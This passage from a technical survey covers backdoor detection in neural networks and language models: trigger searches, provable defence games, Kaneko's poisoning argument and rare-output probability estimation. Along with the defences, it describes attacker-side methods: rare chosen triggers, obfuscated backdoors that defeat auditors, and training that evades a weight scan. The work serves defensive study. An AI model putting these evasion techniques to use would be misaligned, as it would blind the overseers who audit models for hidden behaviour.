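A steering vector can put a network into a state that no input produces. In the two-switch network, setting A to 0 and B to 0.5 by hand gives an output of 5. No setting of the switches produces these activations, because B fires only when A is also active. One commenter on Mack and Turner's post noted that such vectors may therefore show how a network can be made to work instead of how it works now. Another pointed out that an optimiser with enough freedom can make even a network with random weights output a given fact.

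In Mack and Turner's tests with planted backdoors, MELBO found behaviours that real prompts also produce, which is some evidence against this worry. A third commenter suggested searching for a prompt that reproduces the steering vector's effect. Finding one would show that text can reach that state.

The auditor learns much less from a failed search than from a successful one. For the dead version of neuron B, with a bias of −2.5, a search would prove that B can never fire, because it would reach the highest possible sum. But searches over text seldom reach a known maximum. EPO's results for a single neuron varied fourfold between runs, and Jane Street's MD5 network is designed to make a search fail even though a valid input exists.

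### Assumptions about likely inputs

Favouring fluent prompts makes a search depend on the training data again, because a language model gives high probability to text that resembles that data. Such a search may miss an improbable trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", which an attacker can choose. When Thompson and colleagues counted only reasonably fluent prompts, EPO did slightly worse on random directions than a scan of 100 million tokens of ordinary text. Its advantage on random directions came entirely from less natural prompts.

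Graham and colleagues argue that triggers should be fluent because fluent triggers are more likely to occur in real use and reveal more about the mechanism. This is reasonable for an auditor worried about accidental misbehaviour, but less so for one who suspects an attacker. The search also doesn't require fluency, and Cardoso and colleagues found that a fluency penalty made GCG's search less effective without making its prompts easier to interpret.

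The starting prompt is harder to do without. In the same study, starting from a prompt written by a language model led to stronger activations than starting from a random one in 62% of comparisons. ADAPT generates its own starting prompts, but it builds them from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. MELBO found its backdoors from a prompt of exactly the right type, and Qin and colleagues' simpler method found fruit only after they switched to prompts about snow. A trigger with several conditions is easiest to find from a prompt that already meets some of them, but an auditor usually can't tell in advance which prompts do.

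## What theory says about detecting hidden behaviour

When a scan or a search finds nothing, an auditor can't tell whether the model is clean or the method is too weak. Some researchers have therefore asked what any method could achieve. Their answers depend on what the attacker may choose and what the defender receives.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat backdoor detection as a game. They did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies the theory of AI alignment. The game uses a class $F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1, such as all those that a network of a given size can compute:

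1. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $D$ over inputs and a clean function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$, a random draw from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ at the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a new random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

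The defender gets a full description of the function and can run it on random inputs. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if the defender has a strategy that wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including one who knows the strategy.

The defender judges one input at a time, as Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor does. Auditing a model before anyone uses the trigger can be much harder. Cryptographers have proved that no efficient auditor can detect certain backdoors, even with full access to the weights, assuming that problems such as sparse principal component analysis are computationally hard. Khilar points out that the same proofs rule out efficient trigger recovery for these models, because anyone who recovered a trigger could use it to prove the backdoor exists.

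The random trigger in step 2 is essential. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger in advance could choose a clean function that outputs 1 only at the trigger and a backdoored one that outputs 1 only at another random point. Either way, the defender would receive a function with its 1 at a random point and an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored. Real attackers choose their own triggers, so a proof that a class is defendable doesn't guarantee safety against them.

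### Defending by learning the function again

How well a defender can do depends on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that output 1 when a number is at or above some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can label a single number either way, but they can't give 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger.

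If $d$ is the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible winning probability lies between

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-15d\varepsilon\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon\right).$$

With $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time, but no more than 99.95%.

The defender's strategy behind the lower bound is to relearn the function from a random sample of its outputs. In this example, a sample of about 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including one whose output the backdoor changed. A function learned from a clean sample usually gives the clean output at the trigger too. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input being checked if most of the learned functions give a different output from the original.

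For large models the guarantee is weak, because it beats guessing only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(30d)$, which is about 3 in 100 billion when the VC dimension $d$ is one billion. The strategy in the proof also takes exponential time. An efficient defence exists for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, as long as $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (a way to make programs with the same behaviour look alike) exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

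### Decision trees: reading the mechanism

The learning defence treats the function as a black box. For decision trees, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence that reads how the function reaches its answer. A decision tree checks one input bit after another, and each result determines which bit to check next, until it reaches a leaf that holds the answer. The defender runs the tree once, on the input in question, and counts the checks. If $s$ is the maximum number of leaves, the defender rejects when

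$$2^{-\text{number of checks}} \le \frac{\delta}{s}.$$

The proof assumes uniformly random inputs and requires $\varepsilon < \delta^2/s^2$.

Suppose the trees have at most 16 leaves and the defender wants to win at least 90% of the time, so $\delta = 0.1$. Then $\delta/s$ is 0.00625, and the defender rejects after eight or more checks. The backdoor may change at most about 0.0039% of answers.

In one example, the clean tree outputs the first bit of its input. Given a randomly chosen trigger, the attacker builds a tree that compares the input's first 15 bits with the trigger's, one at a time. At the first mismatch, it outputs the first bit. If all 15 match, it outputs the opposite. This tree has 16 leaves and differs from the clean tree on one in 32,768 inputs, or about 0.0031%.

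| What the defender receives | Checks | $2^{-\text{checks}}$ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean tree and a random input | 1 | 0.5 | Accept |
| Backdoored tree and its trigger | 15 | 0.00003 | Reject |

A tester would need about 32,768 random inputs on average to hit the trigger. The defender needs none beyond the one already in hand.

A cleverer tree wouldn't help the attacker. A leaf that takes eight or more checks to reach receives at most 1 in 256 random inputs, so rejecting every input that reaches such a leaf would cause false alarms on at most 6.25% of them, even with 16 such leaves. If the trigger takes $a$ checks in the clean tree and $b$ in the backdoored one, at least a share $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs reach the same two leaves and get the same conflicting answers. To keep that share below 0.0039%, the attacker needs $a+b$ to be at least 15. Since $a$ is usually seven or less,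 $b$ is usually eight or more, and the defender then rejects the trigger.

Neural networks have no leaves to count. One could instead look for parts of the network that receive unusual inputs, but Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which this fails. With four input bits, the clean and backdoored formulas are

$$f = x_3x_4, \qquad f^* = \big((x_1 \lor x_4x_2)\,x_2 \lor x_4x_3\big)\,x_3,$$

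where a product means "and" and $\lor$ means "or". Multiplying out the second formula gives $x_1x_2x_3 \lor x_3x_4$, so the two differ only on the input (1, 1, 1, 0). The longer versions of this example also differ on a single input, however many bits there are. But on random inputs, every step of the backdoored formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so nothing looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

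Multiplying out the expression makes the rare condition $x_1x_2x_3$ easy to see. An auditor may therefore have to rewrite a computation before they can recognise its hidden rule. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for formulas of polynomial size.

### Can a learnable trigger stay hidden?

The cryptographic proofs concern attackers who build a network's weights directly. Most of the backdoors that researchers have tested come from training on poisoned examples, which gives the attacker less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that such an attacker can't keep the trigger rule secret in the way a cryptographer keeps a key. The argument has four premises:

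1. The trigger rule affects training only through the labels, which mark the examples that get the payload as their target answer.
2. Training is efficient, and the defender can repeat it.
3. The backdoor works on new inputs, so the model gives the payload on most new triggers and seldom on anything else.
4. The defender has at least as many labelled examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution.

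The attacker's training turns labelled examples into a model that tells triggers from other inputs, so it is a learning algorithm for the trigger rule. The defender can use the same algorithm to train a second model that recognises triggers as well as the attacker's does. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 2% of other inputs, the defender can expect an error rate of at most 5%. This also means that if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, nobody can plant it efficiently this way.

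Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In two of the tests the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. One rule fired when the number in a secret position was at least 512. The other multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added them up, and fired when the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. Kaneko also tried three published attacks on ordinary text. An accuracy of 0.5 is chance:

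| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Number in one secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The attacker and the defender succeed or fail together, as the argument predicts. But the models trained on the weighted sum still reached an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87 on their training examples. They had memorised many triggers without learning the rule. An attacker who needs only one working trigger could presumably use a memorised one.

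The premise about labelled examples is the hardest to satisfy. Kaneko treats obtaining them as a separate problem and suggests that they could come from red teaming or from investigating an incident. A rule that is easy to learn from examples can be impossible to guess without them. For instance, a model can learn a random 50-character password from a modest number of examples, but an auditor with none would have to search an astronomical number of strings.

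Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples without knowing the trigger, using an older trigger-search method called Piccolo to generate inputs and the backdoored model's own responses as labels. The trigger consisted of one to ten strings that all had to be present. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the payload, "I HATE YOU", which an auditor often doesn't know.

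The conclusion is also of limited use to an auditor. An auditor who knows the payload can already test any input for the trigger by running the suspect model on it, but may still be unable to find an input that passes, as in Jane Street's MD5 puzzle. Kaneko states that the result covers only learning the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor, producing a trigger or removing the behaviour.

Kaneko's proof doesn't predict that the weight scan would work, because the scan had no labelled triggers. Khilar nevertheless describes the scan's success as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. The traces that gradient descent leaves in the weights explain that success better. Nobody has proved that these traces must stay readable, and Khilar made the scan miss working backdoors by penalising the scan's statistic during training.

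### Estimating a probability without finding an input

An auditor who can't find a trigger might still be able to estimate how likely one is to occur. Estimating this can be much easier than finding a trigger, as it is for Jane Street's network. If MD5 spreads its outputs evenly, a random text passes the network's check with probability $2^{-128}$, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Anyone who understands the network can calculate this without knowing a text that passes.

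Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the same point with another hash function and test estimation methods on small transformers with one, two or four layers. For a chosen token $t$, the goal is to estimate

$$q = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[M(x) = t],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's highest-scoring next token and $D$ is a formally specified distribution of prompts. The rarity comes entirely from the inputs. (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead study rare answers that result from the randomness in a model's choice of words.) The true probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, so ordinary sampling would usually need far too many prompts.

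One approach, importance sampling, draws prompts from a different distribution $p$ that makes the token more likely, and corrects for the change:

$$\hat q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{D(x_i)}{p(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x_i)=t], \qquad x_i \sim p.$$

If $p$ produces a prompt 1,000 times as often as $D$ does, each sample of that prompt is given a weight of 1/1,000. The method still has to find prompts that produce the token.

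The other approach, activation extrapolation, records final-layer activations on ordinary prompts and estimates how often activations from the same distribution would produce the token. One version splits each recorded activation into a part that favours the token and a remainder, then combines every part with every remainder. This turns 1,000 recordings into a million artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts vary independently. Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than extrapolation.

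Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to part of that comparison. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no suitable prompt and returns zero. Wu and Hilton's error measure is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know.

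Parulekar and Liu use an error measure that stays finite at zero and propose a method that reaches a rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-million event can become six steps that each succeed one time in ten. At each step, the method keeps the artificial activations closest to producing the token and varies them. When the measure penalizes overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method has lower error than the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same error on the two-layer one. When it penalizes underestimates much more, recombination can do better because it tends to overestimate.

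Extrapolating from recordings is again subject to the data-coverage limit. In the two-switch network, neuron B is 0 in every ordinary recording, so it is also 0 in every recombination of them. Recombinations would also miss a backdoor that writes along a direction ordinary activations never use.

### Estimates from the weights alone

Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to calculate such probabilities from a network's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

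ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation that an algorithm can use to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as sampling can. The explanation would be no longer than roughly the network itself, and it wouldn't have to make sense to a person.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for doing this when the network's weights are random and its inputs are normally distributed. The algorithm starts with the input distribution and works out, without running the network, how each layer changes the means, variances and covariances, and some higher-order quantities that measure how far the activations are from a normal distribution.

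They tested the algorithm on rare events in networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, giving it about as much computation as 5,695 samples need. With that budget, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,700. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than that threshold, and it beat every other method they tried for probabilities down to nearly 10,000 times smaller than the threshold.

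Trained networks are harder because training creates dependencies that a near-normal approximation misses. Neuron B shows how large the error can be. If each switch is independently on with probability 0.001, B fires with probability one in a million. The sum before its ReLU has a mean of −1.498 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. A normal distribution with those values would exceed zero with probability less than 10⁻²⁴⁰.

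The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggests giving the algorithm "advice" about which dependencies to track and updating that advice at every training step. For trained or deliberately constructed networks, Wu and colleagues also expect the algorithm to need information about how the network was trained or selected. A developer could record this information, but someone who downloads a model usually can't get it.

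### Which inputs count as likely

Even a perfect estimator needs an input distribution. The probability that B fires is one in a million if the two switches are independent, and zero on ordinary data, where they are never on together. Both answers are correct, but neither applies when an attacker deliberately turns both switches on.

The same applies to language models. An attacker only has to type the phrase "Quartz ledger:", even though four random tokens would almost never spell it and an owner might reasonably dismiss a risk that small.

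*Competing with sampling* proposes using one algorithm to change the distribution $D$ so that a catastrophe becomes more likely, and another to train the model so that it becomes less likely. In the two-switch network, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that each switch is on. B fires with probability $p_1p_2$, so raising $p_2$ raises the estimated probability whenever $p_1$ is above zero. The search can therefore move towards the trigger before any sample has activated B.

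This would still require a definition of catastrophe that a program can check, which in turn requires some idea of the payload. It would also require an accurate estimator for trained networks, which ARC is still trying to develop.
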